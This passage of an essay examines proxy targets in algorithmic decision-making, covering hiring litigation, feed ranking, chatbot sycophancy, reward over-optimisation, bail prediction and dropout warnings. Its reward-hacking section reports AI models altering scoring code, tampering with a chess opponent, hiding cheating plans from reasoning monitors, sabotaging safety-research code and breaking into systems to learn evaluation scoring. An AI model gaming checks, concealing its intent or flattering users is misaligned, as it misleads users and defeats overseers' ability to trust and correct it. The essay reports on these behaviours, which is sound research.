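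This is the adversarial failure that Manheim and Garrabrant describe, but adapting isn't always harmful. If the score rewards a skill and an applicant learns it by taking a course, the employer gains too. Slee separates honest from false information, and responses that serve the system's purpose from those that undermine it. Honest information can still undermine it. In his example, an employer filters applicants only by education. As long as a degree is easier to get for capable people than for others, only capable people find it worth the effort, and the filter works without supervision. Economists call this a separating equilibrium. If a degree is equally easy for everyone, the result is a pooling equilibrium, in which all applicants get a degree and the employer learns nothing from it, although nobody has lied.

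Language models can make cover letters less informative to employers. Suppose 20 of 100 applicants suit a job. These 20 know the work, so they can write a convincing letter in an hour, while the others would need four. If every applicant is willing to spend up to two hours on a letter, the employer receives 20 convincing letters, all from suitable people. With a language model, anyone can produce one in five minutes. The employer then receives 100 convincing letters, and choosing among them is no better than choosing at random. The letters may all be better written than before, but they were informative because unsuitable people found them hard to write.

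This loss matters less for jobs that don't require writing, because the letter partly measured a skill the employer did not need. A capable mechanic who writes badly may be judged more fairly if a model helps write the letter. But employers who can no longer learn about applicants from their letters will probably rely more on evidence that is harder to produce on demand, such as degrees and well-known former employers. That would hurt the people with unusual backgrounds whom Li and colleagues' exploring model was meant to find.

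If an employer ranks applications with a language model that gives higher marks to prose like its own, applicants who happen to write with the same model will move up the list without being any better suited to the job. The employer could check for this by having the model rewrite a set of real CVs without changing any facts, then comparing the scores of the two versions.

Because the exploration bonus rewards unusual records, applicants could also exploit it by making themselves look unusual, for example by listing an obscure qualification. Li and colleagues' results come from applicants who did not know about any bonus.

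Employers can respond with rules for applicants, such as a ban on AI-written letters, and with checks to enforce them. Slee calls such rules guardrails and warns that they turn the owner of an algorithm into a kind of government, which decides what behaviour is acceptable and polices it. The controls, he adds, may become arbitrary and restrictive. He notes that Google keeps its ranking method secret to make manipulation harder, though nobody would accept a secret tax code. Employers face the same conflict, because applicants can hardly challenge a score without knowing how it works, but that knowledge also lets them game it.

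### Mobley v. Workday

When Dastin wrote about Amazon in 2018, critics of AI told him that suing an employer over automated hiring could be extremely difficult, because applicants might never learn that a machine had assessed them. The most prominent American case shows that such suits are difficult. Mobley, a job applicant, is suing Workday in a federal court in California, claiming that its recommendation system puts applicants at a disadvantage because of their race, age or disability. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) explains that Mobley argues Workday is liable as an "agent" of the employers that use its software, rather than as his employer. In July 2024 the court refused to dismiss the case.

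Mobley relies mainly on disparate impact, the theory that a practice can be unlawful if it harms a protected group more than others without good reason, even if nobody intended this. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the federal laws against job discrimination, supported him early in the case. In April 2025 President Trump ordered the commission and the Justice Department to stop using the theory in enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. The order did not end Mobley's private lawsuit.

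On 16 May 2025 the court gave preliminary approval for people aged 40 and over to join the age claim as a group. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) describes this as the first of two steps. In the first, the plaintiffs can notify others and collect evidence. In the second, the court looks more closely at whether the group belongs together. Applicants had until 7 March 2026 to join, and more than 15,000 did, according to Wiggins Childs' *Federal court authorizes notice in lawsuit challenging AI hiring software* (2026), a press release from the plaintiffs' lawyers.

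Workday has also argued that the federal age discrimination law protects employees, but not job applicants, against disparate impact. HR Dive reports that two federal appeals courts have agreed with this view and that the California district court disagreed in 2017. Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, sums up another ruling on the complaint, issued on 6 March 2026, as "not much, carry on". Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports that in June 2026 the judge also allowed claims under California law to proceed, because Workday has its headquarters there. Lawyers at Duane Morris stress that this was not a final ruling on the merits. On a motion to dismiss, a court asks whether the plaintiffs would have a case if everything they allege were true. No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminates against anyone, or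 whether Workday would be liable if it did.

The plaintiffs now also want to represent applicants nationwide in claims about race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November 2026 Workday opposed this and asked the court to break up the age group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its two filings. The plaintiffs object to three features. Candidate Skills Match compares a CV with a job posting, Spotlight measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch finds past applicants for recruiters to reconsider. Workday says that two companies built them with different data, that each employer decides whether to switch them on, and that the employers' own staff decide whom to reject. It also argues that, for the great majority of the 15,000, "there is no evidence" that any of these features scored them.

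Workday also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same experience, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had switched on one of the features and at nearly 500 that had not. This weakens any claim that a rejection is evidence of the software's effect. But it doesn't show that the software is harmless, because employers reject most applicants with or without it. At the company that Li and colleagues studied, human recruiters made every decision and turned down 95% of applicants on their CVs alone. If a tool halved older applicants' chances of an interview from 6% to 3%, nearly all of them would still report the same experience.

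Detecting such an effect would require comparing the scores and results of older and younger applicants with similar qualifications. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the parties exchanged do not contain it. Judge Rita Lin is due to hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

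## Feeds and chatbots trained on users' reactions

Companies that run feeds and chatbots can record how people react to nearly everything they show them, whereas an employer rarely learns anything more about the applicants it rejects. Every click, minute of viewing and thumbs-up can serve as a label at almost no cost. But people click on videos they later regret watching and approve of wrong answers, so their reactions are only a proxy for how much they benefit.

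Naughton's example of machine learning was YouTube, which used viewing time as a proxy for interest. Critics have blamed its recommendations for leading people to political extremism.

### How YouTube changed its proxy

YouTube's own account of its recommendations describes a series of proxies. In 2008 YouTube showed everyone the most popular videos, and few people watched them. It also learned from clicks, but by 2011 it had noticed that a click doesn't mean somebody watched the video. A tennis fan looking for Wimbledon highlights might click on several videos with misleading titles before finding the highlights. In 2012 YouTube therefore began using viewing time as well, and the number of views immediately fell by 20%.

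Some YouTube creators tried to adapt by making shorter videos so that more viewers would reach the end, while others made longer ones to increase watch time. YouTube told them that neither was sure to work, because it was optimising for how much a video added to a whole viewing session.

Viewing time is also a flawed measure, because people sometimes stay up late watching things they would rather have skipped. YouTube now asks some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars and counts only the time spent on videos rated four or five. Most people don't answer, so a model predicts the ratings they would have given. Even perfect predictions would favour a flat-Earth video if its viewers loved it. YouTube therefore also trains a model on human evaluators' judgements of quality, and since 2019 it has demoted "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules.

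### Does YouTube lead people to extremism?

In *YouTube, the Great Radicalizer*, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci (2018) made the best-known case against the recommendations before that last change. She wrote that after she had watched several Donald Trump rallies, YouTube began to suggest white supremacist rants and Holocaust denial. On a new account, videos of Hillary Clinton and Bernie Sanders led to left-wing conspiracy theories. Even videos about jogging led to videos about ultramarathons.

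Her explanation was that Google, which owns YouTube, earns more from advertising the longer people watch. The algorithm seemed to have learned that people are drawn to material more extreme than what they started with. She compared YouTube to a restaurant that keeps serving sugary, fatty food until its customers' tastes adjust and they want more of it.

Tufekci acknowledged that good data were hard to get. Her accounts show what YouTube suggested to somebody who followed its suggestions, but not how many people did so, what they would have watched otherwise, or whether their opinions changed. Early research mostly supported her view. According to *Systematic review*, a 2022 survey of the field, six of seven studies of extremist content implicated the recommender in creating paths towards it.

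Later audits are less alarming. Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, trained 100,000 automated accounts. Each watched 100 videos from one part of the political spectrum and then followed the "up next" suggestions for up to 20 videos. On a scale from −1 (very left) to +1 (very right), the average slant of like-minded videos moved very slightly, from −0.75 to −0.79 for the very left accounts and from 0.77 to 0.79 for the very right ones.

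However, the share of suggestions from conspiratorial, extremist or otherwise problematic channels grew as the accounts followed more suggestions. It never exceeded 2.5%, but more than 32% of the accounts encountered at least one such suggestion, as did up to 40% of the very right-wing accounts. Even at 2.5% per suggestion, somebody who follows 20 suggestions has a 40% chance of encountering at least one video from these channels.

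Real people do not follow every suggestion. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, recorded what 1,181 Americans watched in the second half of 2020 and what YouTube had suggested to them. A small group who had earlier expressed strong resentment about race and gender did most of the viewing of extremist channels and of "alternative" ones, a broad category that includes Joe Rogan's. They often subscribed to these channels or reached them through links on other sites. Only 3% of the people without such a subscription watched a video from one of these channels because of a recommendation. The researchers treat this as a lower bound, and even a small percentage of YouTube's billions of users is a lot of people.

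To find out what people would have watched without the recommender's influence, or without their own, researchers need a comparison. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, built one from the viewing histories of 125 real people, most of them consumers of far-right videos. Four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos from a person's history, so YouTube had the same information about each. One account went on to watch the next 60 videos that the person had actually chosen. The others let YouTube decide, by taking its top suggestion or a random one from the sidebar or homepage. The researchers then calculated

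preference = partisanship of the person's own choices − partisanship of YouTube's choices.

On average, people chose more partisan videos than YouTube would have chosen for them. The gap was widest for the heaviest viewers of far-right material. When an account with a far-right history switched to moderate videos, far-right suggestions disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 videos, though a few remained on the homepage after 90.

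This is the best evidence that the recommender moderates what people watch, but the method counts everything a person chooses as their own preference. If years of recommendations had shaped that preference, as in Tufekci's restaurant analogy, the method would still attribute it to the person. The method also doesn't account for how suggestions and choices combine. If 28 of 30 suggestions are mild, an account that picks at random will mostly see mild videos, but a viewer drawn to the other two can pick one of them every time.

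*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether recommendations change opinions. In four experiments, nearly 9,000 people watched videos about gun control or the minimum wage on a site resembling YouTube. In three of the experiments, some viewers got suggestions that mostly agreed with the video they had just watched, and others got an even mix. The slanted suggestions changed what people watched but had no detectable polarising effect on their political attitudes. The fourth experiment, which used sequences of increasingly extreme videos, found no substantial effect either. The sessions lasted only 15 to 30 minutes, so the experiments can't rule out effects that build up over years or that occur in a few vulnerable people.

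Together, these studies give little support to the idea that YouTube has been turning large numbers of ordinary viewers into extremists since 2019, but they cannot settle whether it did so before. YouTube says that demoting borderline videos led Americans to spend 70% less time watching them through recommendations from channels they did not subscribe to. The audits therefore tested a system whose objective YouTube had already corrected, and nobody outside the company can rebuild the version Tufekci used.

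YouTube also disputes that extreme material ever increased viewing time. When it demoted sensational tabloid videos, total viewing time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months. That is evidence against Tufekci's explanation, although the total could rise even if a minority of viewers watch more when the material is more extreme.

Recommendations may also influence what creators make, which audits of viewers would miss. *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (Chandio and Nithyanand, 2026) compared 52 Americans who had become much more willing to support illegal or violent political action over a year with 286 whose attitudes had changed less. The videos the first group watched contained 13% more grievance language and 6.8% more anger, and the channels it favoured produced 39.8% more anger. Channels' output influenced what people watched more than the reverse, but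 the first group's viewing of angry videos also seemed to encourage channels to make them.

The groups are small, and sorting people into them was error-prone. Each person answered questions on two topics, and the researchers used whichever answer had moved further towards extremism. The larger of two random fluctuations is usually positive, so some of the 52 may simply have answered differently on the day.

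### What Twitter's ranking amplified

Evidence that a feed favours hostile material is stronger for Twitter, now called X. In 2023 its ranking algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement with each tweet, such as replying, retweeting or lingering on it for two minutes. Such a prediction doesn't include the reason for the reaction. If one tweet draws angry replies from 10% of readers and another draws grateful replies from 4%, ranking by replies places the first tweet higher.

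Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, studied 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users rated all of these tweets in random order. The table shows how the ranked tweets differed from the recent ones, in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the ratings varied.

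| What users rated | Difference |
|---|---|
| Author's anger, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Author's anger, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Users liked the ranked tweets slightly more overall, but they liked the ranked political tweets less than the recent ones. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the ranked feed. So the ranking held people's attention while giving them political tweets they said they didn't want.

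People may enjoy political fights and be embarrassed to admit it, and the survey can't rule this out. But the company still has two conflicting measures of what users want, and no obvious reason to trust only the one that helps it sell advertising.

Ranking by what users say they want can also reduce how much they see from the other political side. Milli and colleagues reordered each user's roughly 20 tweets by that user's answers and kept the top ten. The new feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but mainly because it dropped tweets from the other side. Attacks on the user's own side became rarer, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. A pool of only 20 tweets may have contained few civil ones from opponents.

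The study measured reactions to single tweets, not lasting changes in attitude. Milli and colleagues point to experiments on Facebook and Instagram that changed people's feeds for up to three months and found no significant effect on polarisation. A newer experiment on X, during the 2024 American election campaign, altered how much political animosity people saw and found a short-term effect. An expert commenting for Science Media Centre Spain suggested that the results may differ because the earlier experiments changed the political leaning of posts, not their hostility.

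### How a chatbot learns from approval

Training on users' reactions can change the content of a chatbot's answers, because the chatbot writes them, whereas a feed chooses among posts that people have written.

Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. They then train it further on examples of good answers, so that it responds to questions instead of merely continuing them. After that, people compare pairs of answers to the same question and pick the better one. These choices become the labels for a second model, the reward model, which gives every answer a number, r. In the usual method, the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

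1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

The AMS used this formula to turn a jobseeker's score into a probability. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the reward model predicts that 73% of people will prefer A. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the recorded choices as well as possible.

In the last stage, which engineers call reinforcement learning, the chatbot answers many questions and the reward model scores the answers. The training program then makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. People don't read most of these answers. The reward model's score is a stand-in for their approval, which is itself a stand-in for the quality of the answer.

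Approval is a flawed proxy for the quality of an answer because people like agreement. In 2023 Sharma and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic examined the company's comparison data. They found that both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with the user to a truthful one. Five leading chatbots also tended to favour agreement over truth, which researchers call sycophancy.

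### The flattering ChatGPT update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users soon posted examples of absurd praise, including one in which ChatGPT congratulated somebody who had stopped taking psychiatric medication. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the update flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

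OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, which measure whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and added more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

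An invented example shows how harmless changes can do this. A user asks about a poor business plan, and the model can give a candid answer or a flattering one. The main signal scores the candid answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.5, while user feedback scores them 0.3 and 0.9.

| Weight on user feedback | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 0.70 | 0.58 |
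| 40% | 0.60 | 0.66 |

Suppose two teams each propose a change that moves 20% of the weight to signals like this one. Training still favours the candid answer when each change is tested alone, but it favours flattery if the company adopts both.

OpenAI's checks before the release included automated tests, a trial with a small number of users and hands-on sessions with experts. The automated test results looked good, but none of the tests measured sycophancy. Users in the trial seemed to like the new model, while some experts said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the model on the strength of the favourable results, which it later called the wrong decision.

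The trial was a particularly weak check because OpenAI judged it partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data it had just added to training. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would probably pass. Checking the American hospitals' cost predictions against actual costs had the same defect.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It also promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let concerns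 about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the metrics are good.

This account comes entirely from OpenAI, which called its diagnosis an early assessment and published no measurements of how much each change contributed. Anthropic's earlier findings make the explanation plausible. But people do not always reward flattery. In a 2024 randomised study by Carro, participants trusted a sycophantic assistant less. That fits OpenAI's distinction between short-term and long-term feedback, since someone may enjoy a flattering answer and still come to doubt the assistant that gives it.

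### The over-optimisation curve

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) of OpenAI measured how far developers can push a model towards a learned score before its answers get worse. Having people judge every answer would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a large reward model instead and called its scores the "gold" standard. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, optimised a language model to score highly on one of these, and checked the results against the gold scores.

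They measured the amount of optimisation by how far the language model had moved from its starting point:

d = √KL,

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the probabilities of its answers have changed. The simplest way to optimise is to generate n answers and keep the one that the small reward model scores highest. The divergence is then ln n − (n − 1)/n, and the gold score followed the curve

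gold score = d × (α − βd).

For reinforcement learning, the curve was

gold score = d × (α − β ln d).

The numbers α and β depend on the reward model. Roughly, α describes how fast quality improves at first, and β describes how strongly the reward model's errors eventually reduce it. The table uses the first formula with invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Answers generated (n) | Distance (d) | Gold score |
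|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 0.81 |

The learned score keeps rising as the number of answers grows, because the best of 10,000 answers will on average outscore the best of 100. The gold score peaks at about 150 answers and then falls. Larger reward models and more comparison data raised this peak in the experiments.

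The gold standard was also a model, so the curve measures how badly a small reward model imitates a large one and leaves out any error in the people whose approval the large one represents. This matters for sycophancy because, if people prefer flattery, a better reward model will learn that preference more accurately. Wen and colleagues found in 2024 that training on human feedback can make a model's answers more convincing to the people judging them, even when the answers are wrong.

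Newer work deals with both kinds of error. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu and colleagues, 2025) recommends a reward that rises quickly at first and then levels off below a fixed maximum, so a model gains little from extremely high scores. In 2026 Shapira, Benade and Procaccia analysed how training amplifies people's bias towards answers that agree with them, and derived a correction that reduces the reward for unjustified agreement. Developers can use it only if they can tell justified agreement from flattery.

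In 2026, Chandra and colleagues used a mathematical model to show that even a perfectly rational person could drift into false beliefs by talking to a sufficiently sycophantic chatbot. Warning the person beforehand did not remove the effect. The model does not estimate how often this happens.

### Models that exploit their grading

For many tasks, a program can check a model's output, so developers don't need people to approve it. For example, they can train a model to write software by rewarding code that passes a set of tests. Passing the tests is a proxy for working properly. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises its score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing what its developers intended.

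Older programs found such flaws by trial and error. In 2016 an OpenAI program trained on a boat-racing game learned to circle through the same three targets because this scored more than finishing the race. GenProg, a program for fixing software bugs, once passed a test by deleting the file that held the correct answers.

Recent models can read the test code and work out a way around it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that models had altered the code that scored them or copied solutions they found among the task files. In 2025, Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research asked models to beat a much stronger chess program. Some models tried to tamper with the opponent or the game instead of playing better moves.

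Developers can look for such plans in the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, found that this caught a lot of cheating. But when they also penalised the model for writing down plans to cheat, it learned to cheat without mentioning them. As Goodhart's law would suggest, the written reasoning stopped being a useful indicator once the researchers trained against it.

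In another method, TRACE, researchers cut off a model's reasoning at successive points and check whether the model can already pass the test. Exploiting a loophole usually takes less work than solving the problem, so a model that passes after very little reasoning may be cheating. The method does not depend on the content of the reasoning.

Reward hacking can also affect behaviour outside the tasks where a model learned it. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), researchers at Anthropic told a model about ways to cheat and trained it on programming tasks where cheating worked. The model then also behaved badly in other tests, for instance by sabotaging code for safety research. Telling it during training that cheating was acceptable largely prevented this other bad behaviour, although it still cheated on the programming tasks. Because the experiment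 made cheating easier to learn than usual, it shows that ordinary training could have this effect, but not how often it does.

By late 2026 the problem was no longer limited to altered test files. METR (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, concluded that OpenAI agents that broke into another company's systems during a security evaluation seemed to have done so mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

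It is harder to say what a model is aiming at when it does this. It may have acquired a general tendency to seek high scores, or it may be repeating a method that worked in similar training tasks. Developers would need to know which is true to predict how the model will behave when nobody is grading it. They can't tell from the score, because a successful exploit and an honest solution receive the same one.

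## Is the target to blame, and which checks help?

How to prevent results like these depends on what caused them. Engineers should collect better records if the existing ones are biased, and replace the objective if it is wrong. But if the objective is what the operator wanted, advice to engineers will change little. Some critics go further and argue that institutions shouldn't base decisions about people on predictions of their future at all.

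### Biased data and opacity

Naughton and many other critics blame biased data and systems that nobody can inspect. This explanation fits Rotterdam's fraud model well, since its training data hardly covered young people and included entries the city did not understand. It fits the American hospitals less well, because their spending records were biased only in that they reflected unequal access to care, and cleaner records would not have removed the problem.

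Opacity makes faults harder to find. It rarely causes them. Amsterdam's model was readable and still did no better than caseworkers in its pilot.

The best way to test such explanations is to change one part of a system and leave the rest alone. The health care researchers did this when they replaced the label, and most of the disparity disappeared. Amsterdam's reweighting of past cases is harder to interpret, because the pilot also involved new applicants.

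### A wrong objective, or the operator's real aim?

Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, mostly blame the gap between the objective and the goal. The boat-racing program that circled instead of finishing is a pure example, and the health care repair is the best evidence outside the laboratory. This view usually assumes that the operator wants to close the gap.

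Overdorf, Kulynych and colleagues (2018), in *Questioning the assumptions behind fairness solutions*, object to treating harm as an accident of poor design, because a company may have chosen a harmful objective deliberately or may have no reason to change it. One of their examples is the navigation app Waze, which critics accuse of sending heavy traffic down unsuitable streets. Suppose a short cut saves 1,000 drivers two minutes each but makes 100 residents lose 30 minutes each. The net loss is 1,000 minutes, but an app that counts only its users' time records a gain of 2,000. The app's objective matches the company's aim of pleasing drivers, and the residents have no way of sending the app feedback.

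Overdorf and colleagues also warn that correcting such a system for fairness can leave the underlying problem unsolved. Uber could give drivers from every group the same chance of finding passengers while still minimising what it pays all of them.

Once an operator learns of the harm, it should be willing to accept some loss to correct it if it made a mistake, and should resist correcting it if it profits from the harm. Amsterdam gave up the savings it had hoped for, which suggests a mistake. The health care manufacturer cooperated too, but this is weaker evidence of its motives, because the new label would have cost its customers little. Twitter had a reason to keep its ranking, because people spent more time on the site with it. England's exam formula was aimed at what the education secretary had requested, though he abandoned it within days of the results.

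Where the operator benefits, Overdorf and colleagues call for regulation, taxation and democratic control. Failing that, they want to help people interfere with the system from outside. Residents have reported false road closures to Waze, and Uber drivers have switched off their apps together to push up fares. Such tactics can work, but they may only move traffic to the next street or make passengers pay more.

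### Objections to deciding by prediction

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) raise seven objections to systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and base a decision about that person on the prediction. Their definition excludes software that sends police to districts, because it does not decide about individuals, and essay-marking programs, because they imitate past judgements. They collected 47 possible examples from 387 reports, articles and web pages, and chose eight important ones to study in detail.

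| Objection | Example |
|---|---|
| A good prediction need not lead to a good decision | A student may be likely to leave school because the family is moving, which extra teaching will not prevent |
| The label differs from the goal | Courts want to know who will commit a crime, but their records show whom the police arrested |
| The system meets people unlike those in its training data | In some places that use one American bail score, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in the data behind it |
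| Social outcomes are hard to predict | A formula using two facts about a defendant did almost as well as COMPAS, a commercial score with access to 137 |
| Technical corrections cannot make a system fair in every sense | When groups have different base rates, a calibrated score cannot also give them equal false positive rates |
| Proper appeals use up the savings | Staff have to explain each score, show people their data and review complaints |
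| People adapt to the score | A proposed score for allocating kidneys would have given patients less reason to look after their own |

Wang and colleagues argue that developers cannot remove these flaws without losing the speed and simplicity that make such systems attractive. The 2023 draft calls the systems "presumptively illegitimate", meaning that a developer should have to justify one before using it. The abstract of the published version, Wang and colleagues (2024), says instead that the approach fails on its own terms.

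Wang and colleagues found some evidence for every objection in all eight systems. This is less striking than it sounds, because they drew the objections from past controversies and then looked for them in prominent systems of the same kind. The evidence is also uneven. For Velogica, which scores applicants for life insurance, it is partial or circumstantial for all seven objections. The researchers attribute such gaps largely to companies' secrecy, which is plausible, but secrecy does not show that a particular system has a flaw.

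Several of the objections also apply to people. A judge who decides on bail is predicting too, and never learns what the defendants kept in jail would have done if released. Wang and colleagues accept that the available alternatives matter and that some uses are harmless, such as a travel agency predicting who might want a holiday. They apply a stricter standard where a public body decides, where people cannot go elsewhere, and where the decision imposes a burden instead of offering an opportunity, all of which are true of a benefit fraud score.

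### Bail decisions in New York

Some economists think that many decisions require only a good prediction. Their standard example is whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying one does not affect the weather, and everyone knows an umbrella keeps you dry, so the decision depends only on the forecast. Wang and colleagues say they have found no real policy problem this simple, though bail comes close.

After an arrest, an American judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. New York State law requires judges to consider only whether the defendant would fail to appear in court. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) uses data on 758,027 defendants who faced this decision in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Judges released 73.6% of them, and 15.2% of those released missed a court date. The researchers trained a model to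 predict missed dates from the defendant's charge, criminal record and age, and tested it on 110,938 cases held back from training.

Judges released 48.5% of the 1% of defendants whom the model rated riskiest. Of those released, 56.3% failed to appear in court. But judges might have recognised the risk and released them anyway because they dislike jailing people before trial. To find out, the researchers compared lenient and strict judges, who had received similar cases more or less at random.

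Suppose two judges each hear 100 similar cases. The lenient judge releases 90 people, 18 of whom miss court. The strict judge releases 80, of whom 15 miss court, so jailing ten more people has prevented three missed dates. The model then ranks the lenient judge's 90 released defendants by risk, and six of the ten it ranks riskiest missed court. Jailing those ten would have prevented six missed dates instead of three. Their outcomes are on record because the lenient judge released them all.

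In the real data, stricter judges jailed an extra 13.0% of defendants compared with the most lenient fifth of judges, and missed court dates fell by 18.7%. By jailing people in order of predicted risk, they could have achieved the same reduction while jailing only an extra 6.3%. Besides being more cautious, strict judges were therefore often jailing the wrong people, while releasing others whose predicted risk was higher.

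The study's best-known figures come from a more ambitious simulation in which the model makes every decision. In the published version, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) estimate that this could cut missed court dates by 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by 41.9% without more missed dates. These figures are less certain because the model would release some people whom judges had jailed, and the researchers assumed that these people would behave like released defendants with similar records. The results were broadly similar under much more pessimistic assumptions.

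The model's target is also a proxy. It predicts missed court dates, the risk that judges must consider under New York law, but judges may care more about violence or racial inequality. A model can therefore beat judges at predicting missed court dates while doing worse on other outcomes they value, a problem Kleinberg and colleagues call omitted payoff bias. To check for it, they measured outcomes that the model had not learned to predict. Releasing people by their risk of missing court also reduced re-arrests, including for violent crimes, and the researchers could design the rule to reduce racial disparities in jailing at the same time. A model trained on murder, rape and robbery did even better on those crimes, which it could reduce by 57.3% at the same jailing rate.

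These checks address much of the objection about labels, though re-arrests depend on where the police look as well as on whether people commit crimes. They do not address the objection that prediction can narrow the options. The model compares only jail and release, but Wang and colleagues suggest another option, helping defendants get to court. Kleinberg and colleagues themselves warn against extending their result to sentencing, where judges also weigh deterrence, retribution and remorse.

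### Dropout warnings in Wisconsin

In 2012 Wisconsin's education department introduced a system that estimated how likely each pupil in grades 5 to 8, roughly ages 10 to 14, was to finish high school on time. It used more than 40 facts, such as test scores, family income and school size. School counsellors used the scores mainly to decide which new pupils to look at first.

*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) evaluated it with almost a decade of data on more than 200,000 pupils. The predictions were good. Nearly 97% of pupils in the low-risk group graduated on time, compared with 70% in the high-risk group.

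The researchers tested whether the scores helped pupils by comparing those just on either side of the cut-off for the high-risk group. These pupils had almost the same score, so a difference in their graduation rates should reflect what schools did with the label. The label seemed to raise a pupil's chance of graduating by 5%, but the uncertainty ranged from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase, so the system may have helped or done nothing. The effect remained unclear when the analysis was restricted to schools that actively used the system.

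One possible reason is that a risk score does not come with a remedy. The department recommended starting with high-risk pupils and offered some training. But Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that the system gave no guidance on how to act on a score, and that there was no record of what schools did for the pupils. Labelling a pupil "high risk" has no effect as certain as that of jailing a defendant, which prevents a missed court date, so Wang and colleagues' objection about prediction and decision is much stronger for Wisconsin than for New York.

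Perdomo and colleagues also doubt that individual scores were necessary. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts, and within a school, facts about individual pupils added little to the prediction. The researchers show that choosing pupils by school and district would have raised graduation rates at least as much as choosing them by individual score. They assume that help works equally well for any pupil who is not already very likely to graduate. They also caution that their finding depends on Wisconsin's strong segregation between districts and may not hold in a place like New York City. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that a system based on schools would also be easier to act on.

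### Does the label measure the goal?

The easiest check comes before anyone trains a model. Coston and colleagues set three conditions for using an algorithm in important decisions. It must be valid (it predicts what its makers think it predicts), comply with the values of the people affected, and stay reliable as time passes and circumstances change. They put validity first because there is little point in testing whether a system is fair if it measures the wrong thing.

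One way social scientists test validity is to compare a measure with a separate measure of the same thing, and this suits prediction systems particularly well. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, used in Pennsylvania, scores reports of suspected child abuse by predicting whether the authorities will later remove the child from home. Removal is a decision by officials, so it may be a poor measure of danger. The tool's developers therefore checked hospital records and found that children with high scores were also more likely to need treatment for an injury. This is good evidence that the score reflects some real danger, but it does not show that the score is equally accurate for all families. Wang and colleagues note that the tool learns from records of public services, which contain less information about families who can pay for private care.

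Teams use ordinary ethics checklists to check that they have done everything necessary before releasing a model. Coston and colleagues object that this takes the release for granted, and would ask first whether a model is appropriate at all. Their paper outlines questions for deciding this but does not test whether teams that use them make better decisions. The health care repair is still the strongest support for asking about the label.

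### Measures that are harder to game

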